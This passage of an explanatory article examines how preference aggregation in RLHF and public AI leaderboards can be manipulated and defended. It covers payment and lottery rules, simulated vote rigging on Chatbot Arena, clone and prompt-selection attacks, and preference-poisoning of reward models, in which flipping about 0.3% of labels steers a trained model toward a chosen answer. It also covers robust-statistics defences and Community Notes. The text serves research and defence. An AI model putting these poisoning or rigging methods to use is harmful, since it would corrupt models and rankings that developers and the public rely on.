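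Sun and colleagues tested two lies on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, using pairs of groups that wanted different things, such as harmlessness and humour. One lie overstated the group's size, and the other exaggerated its disagreement with the other group. Both lies got the group a model it liked better but also raised its payment, and honesty was best in every case they tried. To save computing, they chose among blends of already trained models instead of training a new model for every report.

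Exact payments require an extra training run for each group. The provider could avoid these runs by comparing models saved during the main run, but this no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee but may leave the provider owing money to some groups. If the reward models' errors never exceed ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences.

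The larger objection is that the scheme requires groups to make payments and to state what each answer is worth to them in money. It assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone. It also puts every person's rewards on the same scale, so a group can't report that it cares more than others. Payments may be acceptable for departments with budgets, but in a public consultation they would let rich participants buy influence that poor ones couldn't afford. The payment formula also works only for objectives that add up benefits, so it can't protect a method that trains for the worst-off against dishonest answers.

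The payments also don't stop collusion. If groups 2 and 3 each claim that B is worth 10 to them, B wins by 20 to 7. Neither group pays anything, because B would still have won by 10 to 7 if only one of them had taken part. An outsider could arrange this by bribing both groups.

Paid labelers need a different kind of payment, since they mostly don't care which model wins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their reports relate to other people's, so nobody needs to know the right answer. The simplest version pays two labelers when they agree, which encourages effort but also encourages labelers with unusual values to report what they expect others to say. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe Hao and Duan's scheme without payments, which gives more weight over time to the labelers who prove most accurate.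 It has a similar weakness when people disagree about values and there is no accurate answer.

Developers could also use machine learning to search for a good rule. An and Du review neural networks that learn auction rules with a penalty for regret, the most that a participant could have gained by lying:

$$\text{regret}_i = \max_{\text{lies}} u_i(\text{lie}) - u_i(\text{truth})$$

During training, a second search looks for the most profitable lie. If it misses that lie, honesty seems to be the best strategy under the rule until a participant searches harder. An and Du consider reliable guarantees for such learned rules an open problem.

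### Drawing one participant at random

Picking one participant at random and adopting the option they name needs no money and no assumption about features. A participant's report matters only if they are picked, and they then get whatever they named, so their best strategy is to name their real favourite.

Under this rule, if a briber pays b of n participants to name an option they wouldn't otherwise have named, that option's chance of winning rises by exactly b/n. The table compares this with the effect of bribery on a majority vote among 1,000 participants.

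| Support for A and B | Bribes for B to win a majority vote | B's chance in a draw, before and after 21 bribes |
|---|---|---|
| 520 and 480 | 21 | 48% and 50.1% |
| 600 and 400 | 101 | 40% and 42.1% |
| 900 and 100 | 401 | 10% and 12.1% |

A briber can overturn a close majority vote cheaply, whereas each bribe in a random draw gains at most a thousandth of the probability. A clear majority protects a vote, but in a draw every bribe still increases the briber's chance of success. The organiser must also collect all reports before drawing a name, because a briber who learns the name first needs to pay only that person.

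The draw can also select extreme answers. If the developer draws a new participant for each conversation, an answer that one participant in 1,000 wants will appear about 1,000 times in a million conversations, even if it contains dangerous instructions.

A developer can replace the lottery with a single model that varies its answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such a model can give every participant the same average benefit as the draw, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. They also proved that pooled reward learning has the same average effect as drawing a labeler for each question and copying their choice, if the model picks answers with the fitted probabilities and people ask it the same mix of questions as in training. This doesn't hold for a model trained hard for high scores, as in the usual fourth step of RLHF, because it may give an answer with 52% support almost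 every time.

Even the version that copies labelers is strategyproof only if they answer consistently. A labeler with a mild preference for short answers might honestly choose them in 70% of comparisons. Choosing them every time would pull the model further towards short answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that in this setting a labeler always gains by exaggerating more.

They also found that a draw can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. This is consistent with the guarantee of 1/k because they measure welfare relative to a coin toss between the two answers, so it can be negative. The worst case arises when a small group cares a great deal about one answer and a large majority mildly prefers the other. The losses were limited in data on kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers. But in the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators,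 some people were worse off than with a coin toss, whether the model followed the draw, used ordinary RLHF or maximized total welfare.

A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. The method then gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so participants have a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are.

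## What have attacks on preference data and public voting platforms shown?

Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers take real votes or labels, add or change some, and recalculate the result. They have studied the public votes that rank AI models on leaderboards and the comparisons that train reward models. Both kinds of data are usually fitted with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, so findings about leaderboards are also relevant to RLHF.

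### Rigging a public ranking

On the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models picked at random, and learns their names after voting. A high rank is good publicity for a developer, and the ranking itself has become a business. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* that Arena had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

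The site hides the models' names so that people judge only the answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this protection is weak, because an ordinary visitor who could also query the models elsewhere could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to simulate an attacker who votes for the chosen model whenever it seems to appear and otherwise abstains. They assumed that the attacker recognises the model 95% of the time.

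| Move | Votes needed | Comparisons the attacker must open |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd place to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last two columns differ so much because the target model seldom appears. If the site picks two of 129 models at random, a given model appears in about one comparison in 65. The "roughly a thousand votes" the study is known for therefore require tens of thousands of visits to the voting page, which are much harder to hide.

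### Every vote moves every score

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can influence a target model's ranking by voting on matchups between other models. The Bradley-Terry-Luce fit adjusts all the scores together until each model's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A model's predicted wins depend on its opponents' scores, which depend in turn on the scores of their own opponents, so a vote on any pair slightly shifts all the scores.

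Suppose A and B have been compared 100 times and won 50 each, while C has beaten B in 52 of 100 comparisons. A and C have never been compared. The fit gives A and B the same score and puts C about 0.08 points above them. If someone adds five votes for B over C, B leads that pairing by 53 to 52, so C drops below B and therefore below A, even though A was in none of the five added comparisons. On a real leaderboard, A and C would also have been compared with each other, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

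Min and colleagues tested this on a public record of about 1.7 million votes, which also covered 129 models. The table shows how many places a model that started in 92nd place gained in one series of simulations.

| New votes | Attacker votes only when the target appears | Attacker uses every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 7 | 14 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

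In Min and colleagues' best-known example, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, rose 15 places after about 27,000 rigged votes, compared with one place after the same number of ordinary votes. They also write that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but the large gains took thousands. Their figures include every comparison the attacker opens, so they are comparable to the right-hand column of the earlier table, not to the 696 votes.

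The gains in this table assume the attacker knows which models wrote each pair of answers. When the names stayed hidden in half of the comparisons, the gain from 20,000 votes fell from ten places to between four and six. Adding 100,000 votes from other users made little difference. Even when the target model never appeared, it rose five or six places.

A more realistic trial used 25 models, about 23,000 votes and a program that had to guess the models' names. An attacker with access to the past votes raised four test models by about five places on average, and one who saw only the published scores raised them by about three. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) found a similar advantage in simulations with more recent models. Voting against competitors as well as for the target cut the number of comparisons the attacker needed by about 70%.

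### What defences cost the attacker

A platform can't rule out rigging, since a rich attacker could simply hire many real people to vote. It can make rigging more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the attacker's total cost as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number each account may take before the platform blocks it, and the three costs are for an account, an action and the program that recognises the target. Without defences, only the last term matters, and they put it at $440.

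Moving from second place to first takes 45,000 comparisons. If each account may open only 100, the attacker needs 450 accounts, which at a dollar each only doubles the total cost. Raising the cost of each action has a much larger effect. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that refusing repeated prompts would force the attacker to spend about $2.20 on each new prompt, or $99,000 in total. That may be too optimistic, because the program that Min and colleagues trained also worked on prompts it hadn't seen before. A large AI company that wants to be first could also easily afford $99,000.

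The platform can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Huang, Nasr and colleagues compared each account's votes with those expected from the published scores. This catches an attacker who votes at random when the target is absent, but not one who follows the ranking in those votes. The researchers suggest publishing slightly wrong scores, so that the platform can detect an attacker who follows them. Larger errors catch more attackers but also make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

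Min and colleagues also got mixed results from defenses. Suspending accounts that gave the same neutral response 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. In one of their stronger attacks, the attacker could lower the detection rate to 20% by casting about a fifth of the votes honestly, and still keep more than 85% of the gain.

Another defense discarded any vote for a model that past scores gave less than a 30% chance of winning. The stronger attacks still raised a model six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. Such a filter also discards honest votes whenever a weak model gives a surprisingly good answer, so a new model that had improved on its early scores would find it harder to rise.

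### Copies and carefully chosen prompts

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the known weaknesses of the Borda count appear in practice, since the fit ranks models as that rule does. It uses about 100,000 votes on 55 models from the same platform. Adding up to 10,000 rigged votes moved some models up by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes.

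Their second attack adds models instead of votes. Adding up to ten copies of another, carefully chosen model raised the target model by as many as 15 places, in one case from 19th to 4th, although most gains were between one and seven places. This is the clone effect from the example with twenty participants, where copying a losing answer changed the winner. The simulation assumes that each copy performs exactly like the original.

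In the third attack, the attacker enters prompts of a kind that the target model handles unusually well and votes honestly for the better answer. Reka Core climbed from 33rd place to 18th after the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian. As few as 500 extra prompts could shift a ranking. Checks for dishonest voting would not detect this attack, because each vote is a fair judgment of the two answers and the attacker distorts only the mix of prompts.

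Adding both copies and prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. How far a model could climb depended a lot on the scores of nearby models, since a small improvement can move it past many others if their scores are only slightly higher.

Fleisig and colleagues took a possible defence from Nauru's version of the Borda count, in which first place is worth one point, second place a half, third place a third and so on. Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented strategic voting and strategic nomination there. The same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru, because adding candidates in the lower places hardly changes anyone's points.

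Fleisig and colleagues built a similar weighting into the Bradley-Terry-Luce fit, but it defended against only the most extreme cases. At their preferred setting, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, while the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. At full strength, the average gain was 4.39.

The suggested defense against the third attack is to sort prompts into groups and weight each group equally. Someone then has to define the groups, which is the same problem as with the similarity weights for reward models.

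### Two votes out of 57,477

Some rankings are so fragile that a handful of votes can decide which model leads, even without an attack. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. Their method uses an approximation to choose votes likely to have this effect, then recomputes the full ranking without them. This confirms every change they report, though a smaller set might exist.

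| Source of the votes | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place. Upsets like these affect the scores most, because in the Bradley-Terry-Luce fit each vote shifts the scores in proportion to how unexpected its result was. If a strong model is expected to beat a weak one 95% of the time, a loss shifts the scores 19 times as much as a win.

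MT-bench rankings are much more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is probably because the benchmark uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But it also compares only six models, so fewer closely ranked models could change places. Using language models as judges instead of people made no consistent difference.

These figures are a kind of margin of victory, and we would expect a tiny margin when two versions of the same model are almost equally good. Which one comes first matters little, except to someone who wants to advertise a first place. Careless voting is a more ordinary problem. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

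Unrelated models can also change the ranking without anyone intending it. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from the real data, the remaining models moved by up to four places. Some of this movement came from having fewer votes, but removing several of the families caused larger shifts than random removals could explain.

### Has anyone rigged the real leaderboard?

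Both groups behind the 2025 rigging studies warned the platform in the second half of 2024. By January 2025 the platform already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and a CAPTCHA. It said at the time that it knew of no attempt to rig the ranking, and the later studies describe only simulated attacks. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a careful attacker's votes would look like ordinary votes.

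In 2025 Meta gamed LMArena in another way, by entering a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to appeal to human voters. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they would get. The released version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Here too the votes were honest, but they were for a model that the public couldn't use.

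The platform's published rules now address this. Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer who tests an unreleased model to promise publicly to release it within two weeks of the score appearing. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and that the platform will remove the model if they differ. In reply to criticism by Singh and colleagues, Arena also said that it would state openly that every developer may test several variants, and would mark the models it had retired.

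Testing several variants is therefore still allowed. Fleisig and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no protection on such leaderboards against added models or carefully chosen prompts.

### Corrupting the labels behind a reward model

Rigged training labels can change what a model does, while a rigged leaderboard misleads people about which model is best. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels but can't alter the answers being compared. The attacker could be a hired labeler, someone who bribes labelers, or someone with fake accounts, and wants one particular answer to score higher or lower than the others.

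In one language-model experiment, researchers used 30,000 comparisons of which of two answers was less harmful to train a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They then tried to raise the score of the answer that the uncorrupted reward model scored lowest. Reversing about 90 of the labels, or 0.3%, was enough for that answer to outscore all the others. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely fell, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

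Wu and colleagues also carried out the last step of RLHF, training a language model with the corrupted reward. The model chose a randomly selected target answer less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels reversed, and 99% of the time with 5% reversed. Existing defences against corrupted training data hardly helped in this experiment.

So few labels were enough because the dataset covered a limited range of prompts and answers, many of them nearly the same. Reversing the labels of answers that resembled the target changed what the reward model learned about that whole kind of answer. The attack was less effective when the reward model judged the movements of simulated robots. Promotion succeeded about 90% of the time in one task with 10% of the labels reversed, but only slightly more than half of the time in two others.

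The 0.3% figure needs some caution. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost. The attacker could also choose which labels to reverse, whereas someone who bribes a few labelers can reverse only the comparisons those people receive.

The experiment used one model size and one dataset, so it can't show how the number of reversed labels would grow with either. The explanation for the small number suggests that it depends on how many comparisons involve answers like the target. If so, a million extra comparisons about cooking would do little to protect a reward model's judgment of medical advice, and developers would need more honest labels on each topic that somebody might want to attack.

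Feedback from ordinary users is probably easier to corrupt than the work of hired labelers, because a company has to identify the labelers and can check their work. Public votes can also influence AI development without entering a training set. IT之家 reports that since September 2025, Arena has sold AI developers detailed analyses of their models that draw on its users' feedback. If that feedback included rigged votes, a developer who tried to fix the weaknesses found in an analysis would be responding partly to those votes.

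### Comparison with the theory

The theorems about computational difficulty concern exact solutions, which the simulated attackers mostly did not need. Fleisig and colleagues tested a slower method that recalculated the scores for every vote and a simple rule that needed no recalculation. The slower method produced the largest single gain, 20 places compared with 15 for the simple rule, but it brought only eight models into the top five, while the simple rule brought in 15. Working out which model to copy or which language to use took less than five minutes for all 55 models on one processor. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, simple rules of thumb often did as well as elaborate optimisation, and sometimes better.

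The attacks got their leverage from the way the statistical fit links its inputs, whether these are models on a leaderboard or similar answers in a reward model. Developers can't simply remove these links, because without them they would need far more data.

Having more votes may protect a leaderboard less than one experiment suggests. Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset from a quarter to twice the original, and the number of rigged votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion. At that rate, Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, would take about fifty times as many rigged votes as their dataset did. But they made the larger datasets by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 votes, which keeps the gaps between models about the same. Under Xia's theorem, the number of votes needed grows in proportion to the total when one option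 is clearly ahead, but only with the square root of the total when two are equally good. Rivals at the top of a leaderboard are often very close, so fifty times as many votes might give only about seven times as much protection there.

### What fixed data leave out

None of these researchers attacked the live site, since that would have corrupted a ranking that other people rely on, so their results depend on assumptions about detection. The public voting record lacks some data available to the platform, such as when and from where an account connects, so a real attack might fail where a simulated one succeeded. It is also uncertain how reliably an attacker could identify the competing models, which is the main skill the attack requires. Fleisig and colleagues assumed in their main results that the attacker knows which models are competing. In their tests, guesses were right more than 80%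 of the time for most open models but only 40 to 50% of the time for OpenAI's models, compared with 25% by chance.

Unlike a fixed dataset, a public leaderboard can change in ways that weaken an attack. If two companies rigged the same leaderboard against each other, their votes might partly cancel out, and a third company might benefit. Competitors also release new models, and the platform can change its rules or recalculate the ranking after deleting suspicious votes. A leaderboard is therefore easier to repair than a language model trained on corrupted labels, which the developer would have to retrain.

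It is also unclear how much of a shift in a reward model would reach the public. Wu and colleagues showed that such a shift can change the model trained with that reward model, but their experiment ended there. A company would normally test the finished model before release and might train it further on other data. These steps should catch a model that has become generally worse, but they are less likely to catch one that has changed its answer to a single question, unless someone thinks to test that question.

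## Can the influence of each participant be capped?

Incentives for honest reporting don't stop a briber, and no identity check catches every fake account. Robust statistics is the study of how to combine reports when some are bad and nobody knows which. The aim is to keep the result close to what the good reports alone would have given.

### The breakdown point

The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest share of corrupted reports that can move the result arbitrarily far. A mean of unbounded reports has the worst possible breakdown point. If 100 participants report numbers around 5 and one of them switches to a million, the mean rises to about 10,000, and a larger false report would move it further.

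The median is much harder to manipulate. If 100 honest participants are ranked by their answers from lowest to highest, the median lies between the 50th and the 51st. Suppose a briber pays ten people from the lower half to report an enormous number. The median then lies between the people originally ranked 60th and 61st, so the result has moved from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of honest opinion. Reporting an even larger number would not move it further. If the attacker instead adds ten fake participants who report an enormous number, the median of the 110 reports lies between the honest 55th and 56th. As with margins of victory, bribing a participant has twice the effect of adding one, here moving the median ten places instead of five.

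If 49 of 100 participants are bribed, the median still lies between two honest answers. If 50 are bribed, the briber controls one of the two middle reports, so the breakdown point is one half.

However, a small shift in percentile can change the result a lot. Suppose 100 participants set a chatbot's strictness on a scale from 0 to 10, and 52 of them want 2 while 48 want 9. The median is 2, but bribing three people in the majority to report 9 raises it to 9. The mean is 5.36, and the same three people could raise it by only 0.24, even if they all reported 10. No single participant can move the mean by more than 0.1. The mean limits each person's influence more tightly here, although it rewards exaggeration, which the median doesn't.

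### Values with many dimensions

When participants report several numbers each, the simplest extension is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each number separately. It can produce a result nobody would choose. Suppose three participants decide how a chatbot should divide its attention among three topics, and each wants all of it on a different topic. For every topic, two of the three reports are zero, so the median is zero.

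The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each report pulls on the median with the same force at any distance, so an absurd report has no more effect than an unusual one. In the example, the geometric median gives each topic a third of the attention. Its breakdown point is also one half.

Both medians become easier to shift as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose 100 honest participants have normally distributed opinions on 100 independent features, and an attacker adds ten fake participants with extreme values on every feature. The median for each feature moves to the honest participants' 55th percentile, a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice. But across all the features, the shifts combine to a distance of √100 × 0.126, or nearly 1.3 standard deviations. The geometric median moves by about one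 standard deviation. Attackers can also tailor their reports to the rule. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which deals with teams of language models, lists both medians among the standard defences in distributed machine learning and notes that later attacks have circumvented robust rules.

### Reward learning with corrupted comparisons

Participants in RLHF compare answers rather than report numbers, so the defence must be built into how the reward function is fitted. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who sees the whole dataset and may then alter a share ε of the comparisons at will, including both the labels and the descriptions of the answers. The paper's method fits the reward function to the comparisons that the function can explain best.

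1. The developer sets aside the share ε of comparisons that the current reward function makes least probable.
2. The developer refits the reward function to the rest.
3. The developer repeats both steps until the fit barely improves, then trains the model with a method that also tolerates corrupted data.

The loss in reward that an attacker can still cause depends on what the comparisons cover. If they vary enough in every direction, the loss is roughly proportional to ε. Under two weaker conditions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. For ε = 1%, these three terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, which must then be multiplied by constants that grow with the number of features.

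Attacks are easier on topics that few comparisons cover, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. If one comparison in a hundred concerns medical advice, someone who can corrupt 0.3% of all labels can corrupt 30% of the medical ones. The method of Mandal and colleagues also needs an estimate of ε in advance and assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features. They tested it only in a simulated grid world.

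More recent theorems drop the assumption about features. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, proved that the loss grows at most in proportion to the share of corrupted labels. The earlier guarantee in *SquareχPO* (2025) grew with the square root of that share, so with 1% corruption this part of the new guarantee is ten times tighter. But the new proof assumes that every label has the same chance of being corrupted, so the attacker can't concentrate on medical advice. Some loss is unavoidable under any method, because lower bounds from ordinary reinforcement learning with corrupted data can be adapted to RLHF, as *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) points out.

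Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but give each one its own correction. If participant i chose answer a over answer b, the model becomes

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a) - u(b) + \delta_i)}}$$

where the fit pays a penalty of λ for each unit of the correction δ<sub>i</sub>. In an ordinary fit, as on the leaderboards, a choice with a 5% chance pulls on the scores 19 times as hard as one with a 95% chance (a force of 0.95 against 0.05). The correction absorbs any force above λ, so with λ at 0.2 the surprising choice has only 4 times the pull.

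Bukharin and colleagues proved that the error in the learned rewards shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, provided that the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. That condition fails if a briber always buys 1% of the labels. The proof also sets the penalty high enough to be equivalent to λ = 1 here. The cap has no effect at that setting, because no label pulls with a force of 1. The theorem therefore applies to an ordinary fit with limited rewards, and the evidence for the cap itself comes from experiments.

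In those experiments, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on two public datasets and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The corrected method won 64.1% of comparisons in dialogue and 62.1% in summarization, against 59.9% and 57.7% for the same training without corrections. It also did better than the uncorrected training when the researchers reversed labels at random. *SquareχPO* notes that random errors are a weaker threat than an attacker who picks the labels, so this result doesn't show how the method would perform against targeted bribery.

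### Limits on each person

These methods limit what one comparison can do, but not what one prolific labeler can do. A limit per person needs a rule that works even when few people have judged an option. On a platform with thousands of options, an attacker can pick one that no honest participant has scored. The median of a single score is that score, so a breakdown point of one half offers no protection there. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore ask for a different guarantee. Removing all of one person's reports must not change the score of any option by more than a fixed amount L:

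$$|\text{score}_a(\text{everyone}) - \text{score}_a(\text{everyone except } n)| \le L$$

A group of F attackers can then move a score by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition. Allouah and colleagues modify the median so that it does, by choosing the score z that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

where θ<sub>n</sub> is the score given by participant n. The first term works like a spring that holds the result at zero. Each participant pulls towards their own score with a force of 1, and stretching the spring by L takes exactly that force. The table shows the result for L = 0.1 when everyone who judges an option gives it 10.

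| Participants | Ordinary median | Median with the spring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

This protection also limits honest participants, since a good option needs 100 supporters to reach its full score. Allouah and colleagues' complete method, Mehestan, first adjusts for differences in how much of the scale people use. It also limits these adjustments, because an attacker could otherwise distort how other people's scores are read. Allouah and colleagues proved that Mehestan recovers preferences that everyone shares once enough people have judged each option, and the number their proof requires doubles when L is halved. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, setting L to 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy when there were no attackers and improved it when there were. They conjecture that no rule with such a limit can always recover the preferences of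 a mere majority when most people judge only a few options.

The public platform Tournesol, where volunteers judge online videos, uses related methods. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes its six steps. Tournesol gives participants trust scores based on prior trust and on who vouches for them, turns these into a voting right for each person and option, and fits a preference model to each person's judgments. It then brings the models to a common scale, combines them securely, and converts the result into readable scores. This is close to taking medians of individual reward models, one of the six designs. Tournesol assigns voting rights before combining the models because, with only a limit of L per account, someone with 100 accounts could move a score by 100 × L.

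### Agreement across dividing lines

Community Notes caps influence in another way. It requires agreement between people who usually disagree, so extra support from one side eventually stops helping. This requirement replaced majority rule in early March 2022, and the platform announced the change to the public and the raters (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

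The core of the system predicts each rating from four terms:

$$\text{rating} \approx \mu + i_{\text{rater}} + i_{\text{note}} + f_{\text{rater}}\, f_{\text{note}}$$

Here μ is the average level and i<sub>rater</sub> measures how generous the rater is. The product at the end represents side-taking, and is large when rater and note belong to the same camp and negative when they belong to opposite camps. Fitting the model estimates f from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to declare a camp. Approval not explained by camps ends up in i<sub>note</sub>, and the system publishes notes whose i<sub>note</sub> is high enough.

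Suppose 15 raters lean left and 5 lean right. All 15 on the left and nobody on the right find note A helpful, while 9 on the left and 3 on the right find note B helpful. A majority count favours A, with 75% approval to B's 60%. If we ignore generosity and the penalties in the fit, i<sub>note</sub> is the average of the two camps' approval rates, which is 50% for A and 60% for B. A hundred more left-leaning supporters would raise A's overall approval to 96% but leave its i<sub>note</sub> at 50%.

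The smaller camp is the weak point. An attacker could open five accounts, use them to rate other notes as right-leaning people do, and then approve A. The right's approval of A would rise from zero to 50%, and A's score from 50% to 75%. If the five accounts instead rejected B, its score would fall from 60% to 45%.

*Gaming Consensus* (2026) showed that coordinated groups can fabricate this kind of diverse agreement in the core model. It also estimates how much effort this manipulation takes, which gives a rationale for the defences X has added. X and Meta both add components to the core model to counter abuse, targeted manipulation and coordinated rating, so an attack that succeeds on the core model might fail on the live systems.

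Attackers may find it more practical to block notes than to get them published. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated coordinated raters who gave false ratings only to helpful notes with a particular slant. When about 20% of raters did this, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes with that slant, while other notes were unaffected. Fewer raters were needed to break the system when they gave false ratings regardless of slant. The coordinated attack is easier to detect, because the number of published notes from one side visibly falls. Like a supermajority threshold, the algorithm's rule makes a note hard to publish and correspondingly easy to block. Such a rule suits choosing a chatbot's principles if leaving one out does little harm.

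### Measuring what each participant changes

A developer could also look for people with unusual influence after training. Wojtowicz and colleagues mainly measure how a model affects people, but they also define how one participant's data affects everyone else. If U<sub>m</sub> is the welfare of participant m under the finished model, the effect of participant n on m is

$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\text{trained with } n) - U_m(\text{trained without } n)$$

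Averaging these effects shows what one group's participation does to another. A second measure estimates what would happen if a single comparison got slightly more weight. It multiplies how far the labeler's choice is from the model's prediction by how much total welfare depends on that question. A comparison therefore matters most when both factors are large, and a developer could check those comparisons first.

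The first measure is mostly too noisy to single anyone out with the amount of data people usually provide. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated all the effects twice, each time from a random half of each person's comparisons, and calculated the correlation between the two estimates, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Data | Comparisons per person | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 0.90 |
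| Food donations | 45 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot answers | 57 | 0.39 |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 69 | 0.08 |

They did not test whether the measure could reveal an attack, and there are reasons to doubt that it could do so by itself. In the earlier vote, 21 bribes turned a 520 to 480 win for A into a 501 to 499 win for B. B stays ahead if any single participant is left out. A wins if any three of B's supporters are left out, whether or not those three were bribed. The measure is also calculated from reported values without checking whether they are sincere, so a bribed participant appears to benefit from the result the briber wanted.

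Retraining without a group of participants would be more useful to a developer who already has a group in mind, such as the labelers from one firm or the accounts opened in one week. It shows how much damage the group could have done, and so whether the group is worth investigating.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a cap based on harm. The developer chooses a reference model and requires that accommodating any one person must not lower everyone else's average welfare more than a set amount below its level under that model. This limits how much a bribed participant can harm others, but it also limits honest people when meeting their needs would greatly reduce others' welfare. When the researchers guaranteed everyone a minimum level of welfare, a few people who needed that guarantee accounted for most of the welfare that others lost, so a search for participants who harm the rest would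 have ranked these people first.

### Sincere minorities

The main objection to every cap is that it can't distinguish a bought minority from a sincere one. If 51% of participants prefer A and a briber switches two percentage points to B, the reports are identical to those of an honest population in which 51% prefer B. A rule that uses only the reports must treat both cases the same way, so reducing the briber's influence also reduces the influence of honest people with the same opinion.

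Methods that discard data do the most harm to sincere minorities. Suppose 95% of labelers prefer one answer and 5% sincerely prefer another for religious reasons. An ordinary fit scores the first answer about 2.9 points higher. A developer who expects 5% corruption and uses the trimmed fit would discard exactly the minority's comparisons and conclude that everyone agrees. This counts as a success under the theorems' assumption that all honest labelers share one true reward function. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias, along with lack of training, among the causes of incorrect labels. Their method flagged 1.2% of the labels in the dialogue data and 10.8% in the summarization data. Claude 3 agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the others, which we would expect whether those labels were mistakes or reflected unusual tastes.

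An outlier may be the only participant who is right. *When Latent Agents Lie* makes this point about teams of AI agents, where an honest specialist can stand out because it saw evidence that the others did not. Similarly, a nurse who rejected a popular answer because it recommended a dangerous dose would look the same as a saboteur.

A cross-group rule protects a minority only if that minority is one of the groups whose approval the rule requires. In the version of Community Notes described above, deaf users spread evenly across left and right would not count as a separate group, and both sides could approve a note that misled deaf users.

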